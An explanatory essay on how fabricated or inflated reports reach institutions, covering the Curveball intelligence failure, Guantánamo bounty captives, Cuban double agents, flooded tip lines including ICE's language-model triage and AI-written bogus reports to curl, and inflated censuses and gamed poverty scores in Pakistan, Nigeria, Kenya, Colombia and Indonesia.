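The committee had approved the idea in July 1952, but the agencies didn't agree on the procedures until 1957. Even then, the FBI, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Staff did not expect to take an active part. The register also relied on matching birth details, so it would not catch a fabricator who gave false ones.

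### Curveball

Burn notices were still in use half a century later, when an Iraqi chemical engineer sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from the man, code-named Curveball. He described mobile factories for biological weapons and claimed he was present when an accident at one production site killed 12 workers in 1998.

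US intelligence agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, largely because of Curveball, they stated with "high confidence" that it did. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile factories to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. Investigators later found no evidence that the factories had existed. Two trailers that troops captured had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

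A presidential commission examined the failure in its 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. The CIA told it that Curveball had probably lied to gain permanent asylum. One CIA officer had noticed before the war that he was more forthcoming while he needed help with resettlement, and that his reporting declined after he received the German equivalent of a green card. Several people had also doubted him well before Powell's speech:

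| When | Who had doubts | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A US defence official who met him | He had a severe hangover, and spoke excellent English although the Germans had said he spoke none | CIA analysts heard about it but kept trusting his reports |
| 2001 | Two foreign intelligence services | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites |
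| April 2002 | A foreign service that also received his reports | His account was inconsistent, and some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators | The service still thought much of his account was true and officially supported it |
| Autumn 2002 | A representative of the service handling him | He had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator | The representative warned that his service would deny this publicly |
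| December 2002 | A CIA officer in the division that dealt with that service | Nobody had properly vetted him | A CIA weapons analyst argued that he was reliable, and her view prevailed |

The official who met Curveball in May 2000 was the only American to meet him before the war, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Germans refused to give the CIA access to him, at first saying that he would not speak to Americans.

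The DIA's human-intelligence service could still have looked into Curveball's background, but it saw itself as only a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts. Analysts could judge whether his factories were technically possible and whether the buildings he described existed, but these checks could not show whether he had worked on a weapons programme. Stout recounts that when one analyst defended Curveball by saying she had confirmed much of his information on the internet, a CIA operations officer replied that Curveball had got it there too.

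The analysts also had an explanation for almost any contrary evidence. Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors before 1995, so when searches for the mobile factories failed, analysts took this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. The wall should have counted heavily against Curveball, but analysts discounted it as a possible deception.

Three other sources appeared to support him, with one report each on mobile facilities. The DIA declared one of them a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report or attach the warning to it. Other analysts used the report again two months later, and its claims reached both the October estimate and Powell's speech. A second source recanted after the invasion. The October estimate attributed its claims about mobile factories to multiple sources, so policymakers could not tell that nearly all the reporting came from one man whom US intelligence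 had not vetted.

The doubts also weakened as they moved up the hierarchy. A memo prepared after the heated meeting in December 2002 listed five reasons to trust Curveball and mentioned only further down that the Germans might be losing confidence in him. The CIA division chief who had heard the warning that autumn said he later passed it to the deputy director, John McLaughlin. He said he also raised problems with the reporting in a phone call with the director, George Tenet, the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such conversation. Tenet confirmed the call but denied that they had discussed Curveball or his reporting. Both said they would have acted on such a warning. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell about the doubts.

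Investigators exposed Curveball through ordinary checks once they could make them in Iraq. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the secret programme had begun at his office. Travel records showed he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. Some CIA managers still hesitated to disown him, partly because they feared having to reverse themselves again if new evidence turned up. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports in May.

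The commission blamed the error above all on the agencies' existing assumptions about Iraq, and Stout notes that the Bush administration was already leaning towards war, so Curveball alone did not cause it. But the agencies' assumptions made his job easier, because he only had to supply details of a programme they already believed in.

The US government also paid for intelligence from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that opposed Saddam Hussein and wanted a war. From 2000 to 2003, the State Department gave nearly $33 million to a foundation run by the group. Much of the money went to a programme that collected information from defectors and dissidents, which the group passed to Western officials and journalists. In late 2003, the DIA concluded that virtually all the intelligence it had received from the programme before the war was useless. The man it had declared a fabricator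 in 2002 had come through the group. However, CIA investigators found that the group's sources had little effect on the prewar assessments, and found no evidence that the group had coached Curveball.

Even crude fabrications can survive if nobody examines them. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The forger had misspelled words and dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. State Department analysts quickly expressed doubts, but the CIA did not check whether the documents were authentic until after President George W. Bush said in his State of the Union address that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgeries as soon as it reviewed them.

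### Prisoners for bounties

In Afghanistan and Pakistan, the United States paid for captives as well as reports. After the 2001 invasion, American leaflets told Afghans that they could "receive millions of dollars" for helping to catch al-Qaeda and Taliban members. An encyclopaedia article on the *Seton Hall study* gives a typical bounty of $5,000 per prisoner. Unlike a reward for a tip from the public, such a bounty buys a person, and the captive's presence can look like proof that the seller has delivered what he promised.

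*Report on Guantanamo Detainees* (Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues, February 2006) analysed Defense Department records on 517 men held at the US prison in Guantánamo Bay. The study came from Seton Hall University's law school, and its two lead authors represented two of the detainees. It reported that US forces had captured only 5% of the men, and that Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan coalition fighting the Taliban, had handed over 86% at a time when the United States was offering large bounties. These percentages are less certain because the records identified the captor in little more than half of the cases.

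The study also found that the government held 55% of the men without determining that they had committed any hostile act, HuffPost reported. These men were not necessarily innocent, because the military also held people for belonging to or supporting al-Qaeda or the Taliban. A captor who received a bounty may still have caught the right man.

The government's side replied in July 2007, when the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy published *An Assessment of 516 Combatant Status Review Tribunal (CSRT) Unclassified Summaries* and a separate response to the Seton Hall study. The assessment classed 73% of the men as a "demonstrated threat". Like the Seton Hall study, it relied on short summaries of allegations that the military had prepared for hearings on whether to keep holding each man. The two teams disagreed mainly about how to classify those allegations, and neither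 could tell from the summaries whether an allegation was true or had come from someone who was paid for handing over the prisoner.

Nobody can therefore calculate from these studies how many innocent men captors sold. Paying a captor on delivery was still a poor incentive, because he then had little to fear if interrogators later found a mistake. Interrogators could not easily find one by questioning the prisoner, since an innocent man and an al-Qaeda member who hoped to go home would both deny belonging to the group.

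### Agents who worked for Havana

A freelance fabricator has to invent his material and hope that nobody checks it. A double agent gets help from the government he is supposed to be spying on, which can write his reports, add true but harmless facts to make them credible, and arrange for other agents to confirm them. The CIA warned in 1952 that the Soviet Union could plant false information through paper mills because the mills had such poor security.

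In 1987, the Cuban intelligence officer Florentino Aspillaga defected and told the CIA that nearly all the spies it had recruited in Cuba since the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion were double agents. Cuban television then broadcast a series about them. The Los Angeles Times article *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* described footage of people identified as American diplomats picking up bags and leaving electronic equipment in woods outside Havana, apparently unaware of the cameras.

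Estimates of the number of agents vary. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) cited a book by a veteran CIA analyst who counted four dozen over almost three decades. *How the CIA burned its fingers* (Painter, 1992) reviewed a book published in Havana that put the number at 27. The Cuban government had reason to publicize its success, but a defector from that government also made the main claim.

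According to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, a former CIA officer and historian counted nearly 100 fake recruits in East Germany, Cuba, the Soviet Union and, later, Russia. Their false intelligence reached senior policymakers for decades. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, betrayed the agency's operations, and in 1995 the CIA told Congress that presidents had afterward received information from Soviet double agents.

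The usual remedies for paid fabrication do little against double agents. Cutting their pay won't deter them, because they aren't lying for the CIA's money, and the state that sent them can protect them from punishment. Recruiting more agents to cross-check their reports doesn't help either if the same state controls them all. Before Aspillaga defected, the reports of two Cuban agents could have agreed simply because Havana had written both.

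## Tip lines flooded with worthless reports

A tip line is a phone number or web form through which anyone can report a suspicion, so its staff can't choose their informants as an intelligence service can. They receive malicious denunciations along with honest mistakes, idle guesses and jokes, and must spend time on each before they can dismiss it. A tip line can fail even if its staff never believe a false report, because checking the worthless reports delays their response to the true ones.

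### How the queue grows

Let a be the number of reports that arrive each day, n the number of staff and r the number of reports each of them can check in a day. If a is larger than n × r, the backlog grows every day by:

a − n × r

Suppose ten people can each check 12 reports a day, or 120 in all. On a normal day 100 reports arrive, 15 of them true, and the staff keep up. Then somebody sends 200 false reports a day for ten days. The backlog grows by 180 a day and reaches 1,800. If the staff work in order of arrival, a report that arrives at the end of the flood waits 15 days, and they check about six true reports a day instead of 15. After the flood stops, the backlog shrinks by only 20 reports a day and takes another 90 days to clear.

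In this example, staff work eight-hour days and take 40 minutes to check each report. If sending a report takes one minute, the senders spend a little over three hours a day on the flood, and the staff would need 133 hours a day to check it. A script can reduce the senders' time to close to zero.

Reports don't arrive evenly, so a tip line can also build up a long queue while it is still under capacity. In the simplest textbook model, which treats the whole team as a single desk, the average number of reports waiting or under review is u / (1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. For a team that can review 120 reports a day, that average is 5 when 100 reports arrive per day, 19 when 114 arrive, and 119 when 119 arrive.

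The operator can check each report faster, but will then miss more of the true ones. Handling urgent reports first shortens the wait for those reports but doesn't reduce the total work, and it works only if senders can't easily fake urgency. Requiring a verified identity would make flooding harder but would deter witnesses who fear reprisal.

### How many tips come to nothing

Some of the best public figures on tips from ordinary people come from Britain's benefit-fraud hotline. A minister told parliament that the hotline had taken more than 125,000 calls by 12 December 1996, and that officials had begun 25,942 investigations by the end of November (Hansard, 1997). The government did not count how many allegations it had fully confirmed.

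Later figures come from *Benefit fraud 'witch-hunt'* (Cowburn, 2018) and *Social Security Benefits*, an October 2025 ministerial answer from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits.

| Period | Cases | Total closed | No result or no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2015 | Allegations from the public | 1,041,219 | 887,468 (85%) |
| 2015–16 and 2016–17 | Allegations from the public | 332,850 | 287,950 (87%) |
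| 2024–25 | All fraud investigations, whatever prompted them | 10,266 | 8,075 (79%) |

"No result" means that investigators found too little evidence to act. That includes real frauds that nobody could prove as well as lies and honest mistakes, so 85% is not the share of tips that were false. The figures also leave out some calls, because they cover only allegations that staff had entered into the department's fraud database, as a minister explained in DWP's *Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb* (2016).

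The remaining tips had some value. The department told Cowburn that information from the public had helped it detect more than £45 million of benefit fraud in 2016. That comes to roughly £260 for each of the nearly 174,000 allegations it closed in 2016–17, before subtracting the cost of checking them.

The department seems to find problems more often in cases it picks itself than in cases that come from tips. At the Public Accounts Committee's hearing for *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), Neil Couling, the department's director general for fraud, said that about 28% of the claims in its targeted reviews turned out to be incorrect. But these reviews also count honest errors, so they are only loosely comparable with tips. Couling said of false referrals from a machine-learning model that "it burns money to look at the cases", and the same is true of false tips.

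It is hard to tell whether tips have improved since 2017. The department received 160,079 referrals from the public in 2024, according to an earlier ministerial answer, also titled *Social Security Benefits* (2025), but held no data on how many had led it to withdraw a benefit.

The people who send tips don't find out either. In a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), the department's top official, Peter Schofield, explained that they receive an acknowledgement but aren't told the outcome, because the department generally has no lawful basis for disclosing it. A well-meaning caller who misreads a neighbour's circumstances never learns of the mistake and may make it again. According to Civil Service World's *DWP rejects call for ‘more ambitious’ fraud and error reduction target*, the department wants to publicise successful outcomes to show the effect of referrals. If callers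 hear only about successes, they may overestimate how often tips are right.

### Flooding as protest

Some people flood a tip line because they want it to fail. In 2021, the anti-abortion group Texas Right to Life opened a website for anonymous tips about violations of a new state law, which banned most abortions after about six weeks and left enforcement to private lawsuits. Opponents used social media to organise a flood of false tips, and one programmer published a script that sent them automatically. The site soon lost its web host, GoDaddy, and its address eventually redirected to the group's home page. The flood drew attention to the site, but GoDaddy's stated reason for dropping it was that it collected personal information about third parties without their consent.

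Utah's state auditor, John Dougall, could not simply close his complaint form, because a 2024 law required his office to run one. The law restricted which bathrooms transgender people could use in government buildings, and his office had to take complaints about public bodies that failed to comply. People sent thousands of hoax complaints within about a week of the form's launch in May. Dougall said none of them seemed genuine, and objected that his office had never asked for the job.

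Staff can reject an obvious joke in seconds, so a flood of jokes does less damage than a flood of plausible false reports, which take much longer to reject. A convincing false tip about a real person can also start an investigation of somebody innocent, which the protester who sent it may not intend.

### Rewards for fraud tips

Rewards can also fill a tip line with weak reports. On 20 October 2026, the US Justice Department announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges over health-care fraud or fraud against certain government programmes. The department's *Justice Department Announces Innovative Whistleblower Rewards Program to Combat Fraud* (2026) presents early payment as the programme's main innovation, since most government reward schemes pay only after a case is finally resolved.

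Such a scheme could attract many poor tips because the award can make even a long shot worth sending. Suppose writing a tip takes an hour, which the sender values at $30. At the minimum award of $10,000, the tip is worth sending if the chance that it leads to charges is above 0.3%. Even someone who reports an honest suspicion but is 99% sure it will go nowhere would gain $70 on average.

DOJ's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) requires truthful, complete and original information in writing, as well as full cooperation, and excludes anyone who actively took part in the fraud. Under these rules, inventing a tip is a poor way to earn money, because a prosecutor has to find enough evidence to bring charges. The rules do less to reduce the number of tips staff must read, since staff have to read a tip before they can reject it. The budget doesn't limit that number either. The $25 million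 reported in Viviani (2026), *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*, would cover 2,500 awards at the minimum rate or about 830 at the maximum, but any number of people can apply.

Paying later would discourage some weak tips, because the sender would have to expect the whole case to succeed, but it would also discourage some good ones. In *The Joker's Wild*, Baker (2026) argues that people should be wary of the new programme, partly because it largely duplicates existing ones. Baker accepts, however, that waiting several years is a real problem for whistleblowers who risk their reputations and finances. An existing DOJ scheme for corporate crime pays only after a successful forfeiture of more than $1 million.

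### ICE's language model for sorting tips

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) runs a much larger tip line, by phone and web form. ICE's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about the web form, estimates that 515,358 respondents will spend 11 minutes each, or 94,482 hours in total. If these reports arrive over one year, they average about 1,400 a day. If an analyst needed half an hour for each, ICE would need about 143 people working 1,800 hours a year to keep up. The notice gives no figure for how many tips prove true.

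In June 2025, after an attack in Boulder, Colorado, ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), announced more staff and resources for the tip line, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line*. ICE had already automated part of the work. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's official inventory of AI uses, dates the system to 2 May 2025 and lists the data company Palantir as its supplier.

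The system uses a large language model to write a short English summary of each tip from the web form, whatever language the tip is in, and to recommend a case category from a fixed list. Analysts see the summary before they review the details, and can get to tips in urgent categories sooner. ICE uses commercial models and has not trained them further on its own data.

The inventory entry lists no check on whether a tip is true. Any such check falls to ICE's analysts, who search immigration, law-enforcement and other DHS databases, write a report and refer leads to the office responsible. A database search can confirm that the person named exists and lacks a valid visa, but usually not that he belongs to a gang, as the tip may allege. Someone with a grudge could therefore invent a crime by a neighbour who really is in the country illegally, and the tip could pass the check.

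The model may also make the analysts' job harder. It has to infer urgency from what the sender wrote, so a liar can move up the queue by alleging something worse. A summary could hide contradictions or spite in the original that might have made a reader suspicious. Analysts can still open the full tip. The DHS entry gives no error rates to show how often either problem occurs.

DHS classes the system as "not high-impact", which exempts it from the stricter risk controls for high-impact uses. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the Trump administration's rules define a use as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A summary and a suggested category arguably don't meet that definition, since a person makes the referral. But when there are more tips than staff can read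 promptly, the suggested category can affect which tips investigators get to in time.

### What AI-written reports did to curl

Curl, a free program for transferring data, is an example of how AI can flood an open reporting channel by making long, technical reports easy to write. Curl's small team relies on outsiders to report security flaws, and for years it paid rewards for genuine ones. During 2025 and early 2026, the team received more and more reports in which AI tools described flaws that did not exist.

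Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, tried several ways to stop worthless reports, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. Reporters hoping for a large reward also had a reason to label every flaw "critical", so the label was useless for deciding what to read first.

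Curl stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that rewards gave people too strong an incentive to find and "make up" problems in bad faith. It also stopped receiving reports through HackerOne, but returned to the platform in March after finding the alternative inadequate.

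The false reports then largely disappeared. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was more than double that of earlier years. Almost all involved AI, yet 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share equal to that before the AI boom or slightly higher, and a larger share of the rest identified ordinary bugs.

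Ending the rewards probably removed some of the motive for junk, but Stenberg gave most of the credit to better AI. When someone asked online what the project had changed, he replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which supports his explanation.

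Better reports did not lighten the team's workload, because confirmed flaws take time to fix and Stenberg also noticed detailed reports that duplicated others. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), the project announced that it would handle no vulnerability reports in July. When the channel reopened on 3 August, the first report arrived within half an hour, but the surge the team had feared did not come. In his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (August 2026), Stenberg counted seven reports by the end of that week, including one real vulnerability of low severity.

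Curl's confirmed share in April was close to the share of British benefit tips that led to any result, but reports about software are easier to test. An AI tool can run a program to see whether it fails, and discard a mistaken finding before a person sends it. It can't run a similar test on the claim that a neighbour works while drawing benefits. But it can turn a vague suspicion into a fluent, detailed report, or write a thousand false reports in different words so that staff can't filter them out by repeated phrases. Tip lines about people therefore don't have the same reason to expect fewer false reports as AI improves.

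## Inflated censuses and gamed eligibility scores

People who inflate a census can win their community seats in parliament, public money and government jobs, whereas people who flood a tip line gain little beyond damaging it. Families list relatives who have moved away or never existed, and local officials let these entries through or add their own. Where aid depends on a household's poverty score, a single false answer can be enough to make the household eligible.

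### Why communities add or hide people

Nigeria uses census figures to redraw electoral districts, distribute federal funds and hire civil servants, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Objections Surface Over Nigerian Census Results*. Pakistan's constitution ties each province's seats in the National Assembly to its population. The formula for dividing federal revenue among the provinces gives population a weight of 82%, as the demographer Saima Bashir (2023) explains in *The Missing Eight Million*. She adds that the formula gives provinces a reason to neglect family planning, so it may affect real births as well as reported ones.

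When a fixed sum is divided by headcount, each recipient gains by inflating its count, whatever the others do. Suppose four provinces, each with 10 million people, split 100 billion rupees and get 25 billion each. If one reports 12 million, it gets 28.6 billion and the others get 23.8 billion each. If all four report 12 million, each gets 25 billion again. But if only three do and the fourth reports its true count, the fourth gets 21.7 billion.

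Taxes, conscription and limits on births lower census counts. Under China's birth limits, parents and village officials left many children off the registers, and some of these children appeared in official figures only years later. Custom can also lower a count. The Pakistan Bureau of Statistics' *Post Enumeration Survey*, a report on a check of the 2023 census, mentions fear of taxes and families' reluctance to give details of female members as reasons for undercounting, and the hope of aid as a reason to report too many people.

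### Pakistan's 2023 digital census

Balochistan is Pakistan's largest province by area but has the fewest people. It has a separatist insurgency, and its two main ethnic groups, the Baloch and the Pashtuns, compete over population numbers. A senator from a Pashtun party told the Herald, a Pakistani magazine, that quotas for civil service jobs and college places favoured the Baloch because their areas had more districts. He wanted officials to redraw the districts by population.

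Pakistan's provinces had accepted the 2017 census only conditionally. For the next one, in 2023, the statistics bureau gave its field staff tablets, recorded the location of every building and followed progress on live dashboards. Counting began on 12 March and was due to end on 4 April, but the authorities extended it repeatedly. Balochistan's total kept rising:

| Date | Balochistan's population | Increase since 2017 |
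|---|---|---|
| 2017 census | 12.34 million | |
| 20 April 2023 | 19.26 million | 56% |
| 6 May 2023 | 20.39 million | 65% |
| 22 May 2023 | 21.98 million | 78% |
| Final result, 5 August 2023 | 14.89 million | 21% |

The April figure comes from Aamir (2023), *Balochistan Witnesses Highest Increase of 56 Percent Among Provinces in 2023 Census*. The 22 May figure comes from a press conference reported in *Digital Census Findings Revealed*, on a property website.

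The inflation was easy to notice. The April counts for the other provinces were only 5% to 11% higher than in 2017. Balochistan's total in late May implied growth of about 10% a year for six years, three times the rate between the previous two censuses. Migration could not explain this growth, because the demographer G. M. Arif found no sign of significant net migration in any demographic source.

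On 6 May, before the count ended, the bureau presented "abnormal trends" to the provincial government and gave it a list of suspect census blocks (areas of about 200 to 250 houses). According to the Press Information Department's *Chief Secretary Balochistan and Chief Census Commissioner jointly Chaired a high-level meeting* (2023), the two sides agreed to act against staff who misreported and to make district officials justify in writing any large departure from past trends. The total still rose by another 1.6 million in about two weeks.

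A committee of demographers examined the sex ratio, median age and age distribution, and recommended a post-enumeration survey, in which staff recount a sample of areas. The survey ran from 8 to 19 July and covered 2,500 blocks nationwide. Only 167 of them were in Balochistan, which has nearly 12,000 blocks. The bureau sent census enumerators to blocks they had not counted before and gave each enumerator a personal guard.

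The survey found that the census had overcounted Balochistan by 33%, compared with about 4% in Sindh and 1% in Punjab and Islamabad combined. It found a small undercount in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Within Balochistan, the overcount was 54% in towns and 25% in the countryside. Removing 33% from the May total leaves about 14.6 million people, close to the final result.

However, the small sample and the large differences between blocks made the estimate imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the overcount runs from 19% to 48%, which would put the population between 11.5 and 17.8 million. The survey is therefore strong evidence that the May total was much too high, but weaker evidence for the specific figure of 14.89 million. The past trend offers some support for that figure, since Balochistan would have had about 15 million people in 2023 if it had kept growing at its earlier rate of 3.37%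 a year.

The survey wasn't fully independent of the census either. When enumerators could not count a household, the bureau assumed it was as large as the average household in that district's census returns. If families had listed invented relatives in the census, this step would have added some of them to the survey's count.

### How the cut was shared out

The bureau had recounted blocks in only 12 of Balochistan's 34 districts, so it had to decide how much to remove from the rest. It sorted the districts into two groups and estimated the total overcount in each. It then reduced each district's count in proportion to the district's reported growth since 2017. Within a district, it divided the cut among subdistricts in the same way, and then among blocks in proportion to their population.

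Suppose two districts in the same group each really grew by 100,000 people, but one also reported 300,000 invented people. They report growth of 500,000 together, and the bureau correctly removes 300,000. The honest district reported a fifth of the growth, so it loses 60,000 real people from its count. The other loses 240,000 and keeps 60,000 invented ones. The method can therefore produce a correct provincial total while the district that cheated still gains.

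The bureau's correction could also distort the number of households. Suppose a block has 1,000 households of seven people, and each adds three invented relatives. When the bureau removes the 3,000 invented people, its formula divides them by the reported household size of ten and deletes 300 households too. The block is left with the correct 7,000 people, but in 700 households of ten. This might explain why, as Javed points out in *What does Digital Census 2023 show*, the districts of Barkhan, Harnai and Ziarat have more people than in 2017 but fewer households.

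A comparison with the electoral roll also suggests that some of the inflation remained. The Friday Times' *Unearthing The Balochistan Census And Delimitation Saga Of 2023*, an opinion piece, notes that Washuk, a Baloch district, had 302,623 people but 65,939 voters, or about 22%. In the Pashtun district of Loralai, voters made up 43% of the population. A remote district may have a smaller share of voters for other reasons, such as a younger population or more adults without identity cards, so the gap justifies a recount but doesn't prove fraud.

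The Council of Common Interests, a body of the federal and provincial governments, approved the final results unanimously. Many people in Balochistan saw the cut itself as the manipulation. The Baloch nationalist party BNP-M called it part of "75 years of exploitation", according to Dawn's *Election delay ‘certain’ as CCI ratifies latest census* (2023), and a lawyer challenged it in the provincial high court, as The Express Tribune reported in *Balochistan census result challenged* (2023). The provisional total would have given the province more seats in the National Assembly, according to The News' *'Assemblies' composition not to be altered'*. It would also have raised Balochistan's share of the revenue divided among the provinces by roughly two percentage points, if the government had applied the existing formula to the new figures.

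Some of the objections had merit. Two weeks after the approval, Bashir complained that the bureau had not explained how it identified the extra people, seven million of whom were in one province. The bureau said the main count had missed people because of poor security, so the census probably left out some real people as well as including invented ones. The survey also did not establish who had inflated the figures. The provincial government was responsible for the fieldwork, but families, enumerators and local officials could all have added names.

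### Recounts and court cases in Nigeria and Kenya

A full recount is a weaker check than a sample if the people who inflated the first count also run the second. In Nigeria, the first returns from the 1962 census showed the southern regions growing much faster than the north, which threatened the north's majority in the federal parliament. Northern officials then carried out a "verification" that found about 8.5 million more people. The federal government cancelled the census and held another in 1963, by which time every region knew that a low count would reduce its power in parliament. The new census preserved the northern majority and put the population at 55.7 million, up from roughly 30 million a decade earlier. That implies growth of about 6% a year, which hardly any country achieves without mass immigration.

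Pakistan's sample was harder to inflate, because a district could not benefit much from adding people unless it knew which blocks the bureau would visit. But a sample is also easier to dispute, because no one recounts most of the people whose numbers it changes.

In Kenya, the dispute over the 2009 census went to court. The census put the population of North Eastern Province, which borders Somalia, at 2.3 million, up from 962,143 ten years earlier. According to Nation's *How North Eastern figures went wrong*, the planning minister, Wycliffe Oparanya, said enumerators had let residents fill in the questionnaires themselves. In August 2010, he cancelled the results in eight districts, five in the province and three in Turkana, as Capital FM reported in *Some Kenya Census results nullified*.

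The courts overruled him. The High Court held that he had no power to cancel census results and that residents should not suffer for any errors the statistics bureau made. The Court of Appeal added that the bureau had had a year to check the figures before publishing them, and that the law required electoral boundaries to be based on an actual count, not a projection. Kenya therefore used the disputed figures to share out revenue and create extra constituencies in the region.

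The 2019 census drew the opposite complaint. It showed large falls in some constituencies, such as Balambala, which dropped from 93,029 people to 32,257. Local politicians and county governments sued, claiming that the bureau had cut the true figures. They claimed that the six constituencies of Mandera county had an "actual" population of 1.77 million, about double the published 867,457.

In *Sheikh & 24 others v Kenya National Bureau of Statistics* (2025), the High Court of Kenya rejected the politicians' figures because nobody had authorised that count and none of the officials or elders who reportedly supplied it had testified. The court also quashed the census results for 15 constituencies. An earlier judge had ordered the bureau to let experts examine its servers and the tablets used in the census. The bureau instead put the inspection team in a boardroom, printed out the published figures,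 and said it had disposed of the tablets. The court inferred that the bureau was hiding something. It also doubted that the population had fallen so far in a region with high birth rates and no evident catastrophe.

The judge said he could not determine the correct population. He ordered a new count of the affected areas within a year and told the government to use the 2009 figures until then. The bureau's head, Macdonald Obudho, responded that those figures were "seriously exaggerated", according to Kenyans.co.ke's *KNBS Explains What Next for Census in Garissa, Wajir & Mandera*. The judge thus punished the bureau for its secrecy by restoring the count that was more likely to be inflated.

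The 2019 results imply an abnormal growth rate whichever side's 2009 baseline is used. The 2019 census counted 2.49 million people in the three counties that replaced the province. Measured from the published 2009 total of 2.31 million, growth was less than 1% a year, which is very low for the region. The bureau preferred its own adjusted 2009 figures, which total only about 1.39 million and imply growth of roughly 6% a year. A growth rate can show that at least one of two counts is wrong, but not which one.

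Earlier censuses don't settle whether the canceled count was inflated. The region's count hardly changed between 1979 and 1989, then rose by 159% by 1999, a larger percentage increase than the one that led the minister to cancel results. An undercount in 1989 could have made an honest count in 1999 look inflated.

### Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

Governments that cannot observe incomes often estimate poverty from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as the type of floor, the number of rooms or whether there is a television. A formula called a proxy means test turns the answers into a score, and households on one side of a cutoff qualify for help. Cheating is easier here than in a census because a household near the cutoff may need to change only one answer.

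In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) studied Sisbén, Colombia's system for scoring household poverty. Scores ran from 0 for the poorest households to 100, and urban households generally needed a score of 47 or lower to qualify for the main benefits. In the early years, the number of households at each score changed smoothly around the cutoff. After municipal officials received the formula in 1997, the number dropped sharply exactly at 47, with more households than expected just below the cutoff and fewer just above.

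We can estimate how many scores somebody changed from the excess just below the cutoff and the shortage just above it. Suppose that, based on the rest of the distribution, we would expect 800 households just below the cutoff and 800 just above it, but the records show 1,000 and 600. About 200 households have probably moved. The method estimates the total but cannot identify which households moved, because most of the 1,000 below the cutoff belong there. It also misses households whose scores somebody lowered to far below the cutoff.

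The timing and location of the cheating pointed to local officials more than to households acting alone. It began when officials obtained the formula, and the drop at the cutoff was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. A family can hide a television, but it needs to know the formula to score just under the cutoff. An official with the formula can get hundreds of families just under the cutoff and may win their votes.

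Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and a colleague tested whether households in Indonesia would respond to a new question by lying or by changing what they owned. When the government interviewed 25 million households for its poverty database, it added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards in randomly chosen provinces. *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (2020) shows that households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey six months later, although the difference faded afterwards. Television sales did not fall, and neither did actual ownership of SIM cards.

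People apparently hid televisions from interviewers but kept buying them. Hiding a television is better for a family than going without one, but it makes the score less accurate because honest households then look richer than their neighbours. The experiment added only two items to a long questionnaire, and households did not know how much each would count. A well-known rule that put a large benefit at risk could have a stronger effect on what people buy. Officials can keep the formula secret or design it to resist gaming, though the Colombian case suggests that a formula shared with every municipality won't stay secret.

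### Checking ages, houses and satellite images

Age patterns can expose invented people even when the total looks plausible. Children aged 0 to 4 in a 2017 census should be about 6 to 10 in 2023. If a district reported 50,000 of these children in 2017 and 70,000 in 2023, the extra 20,000 must have moved in, been missed by the first count or been invented. Demographers call this cohort analysis, and Pakistan's bureau used it to group districts for its survey. The method cannot check children born since the last census, so invented babies are harder to detect than invented teenagers. If both censuses exaggerated every age group by the same proportion, the age pattern and growth rate will both look normal.

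Average household size helps detect families that add relatives, but not officials who invent whole households of normal size. Recording the location of every building makes it harder to invent households, though it doesn't show how many people live in each building. Fingerprints can reveal that one person has registered twice, but census takers who rely on a relative to say who lives in a house have no fingerprints to compare.

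Satellite images provide evidence that local officials don't control. Analysts count buildings and multiply by the average number of residents per building, which they estimate from surveys of small areas. If a district has 10,000 occupied houses with an average of five to eight people in each, its population should be between 50,000 and 80,000. A reported population of 150,000 would justify a recount, but an official who raised the count from 65,000 to 78,000 would escape notice. The images also miss nomads who have moved on, and analysts may mistake empty houses for occupied ones. These problems are serious in places like north-eastern Kenya, where many people herd livestock.

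Many global population maps can't be used to check a census because they start with the census total and use satellite data only to spread it across the land. If the census inflates a province's population, the map assigns locations to the invented people too.

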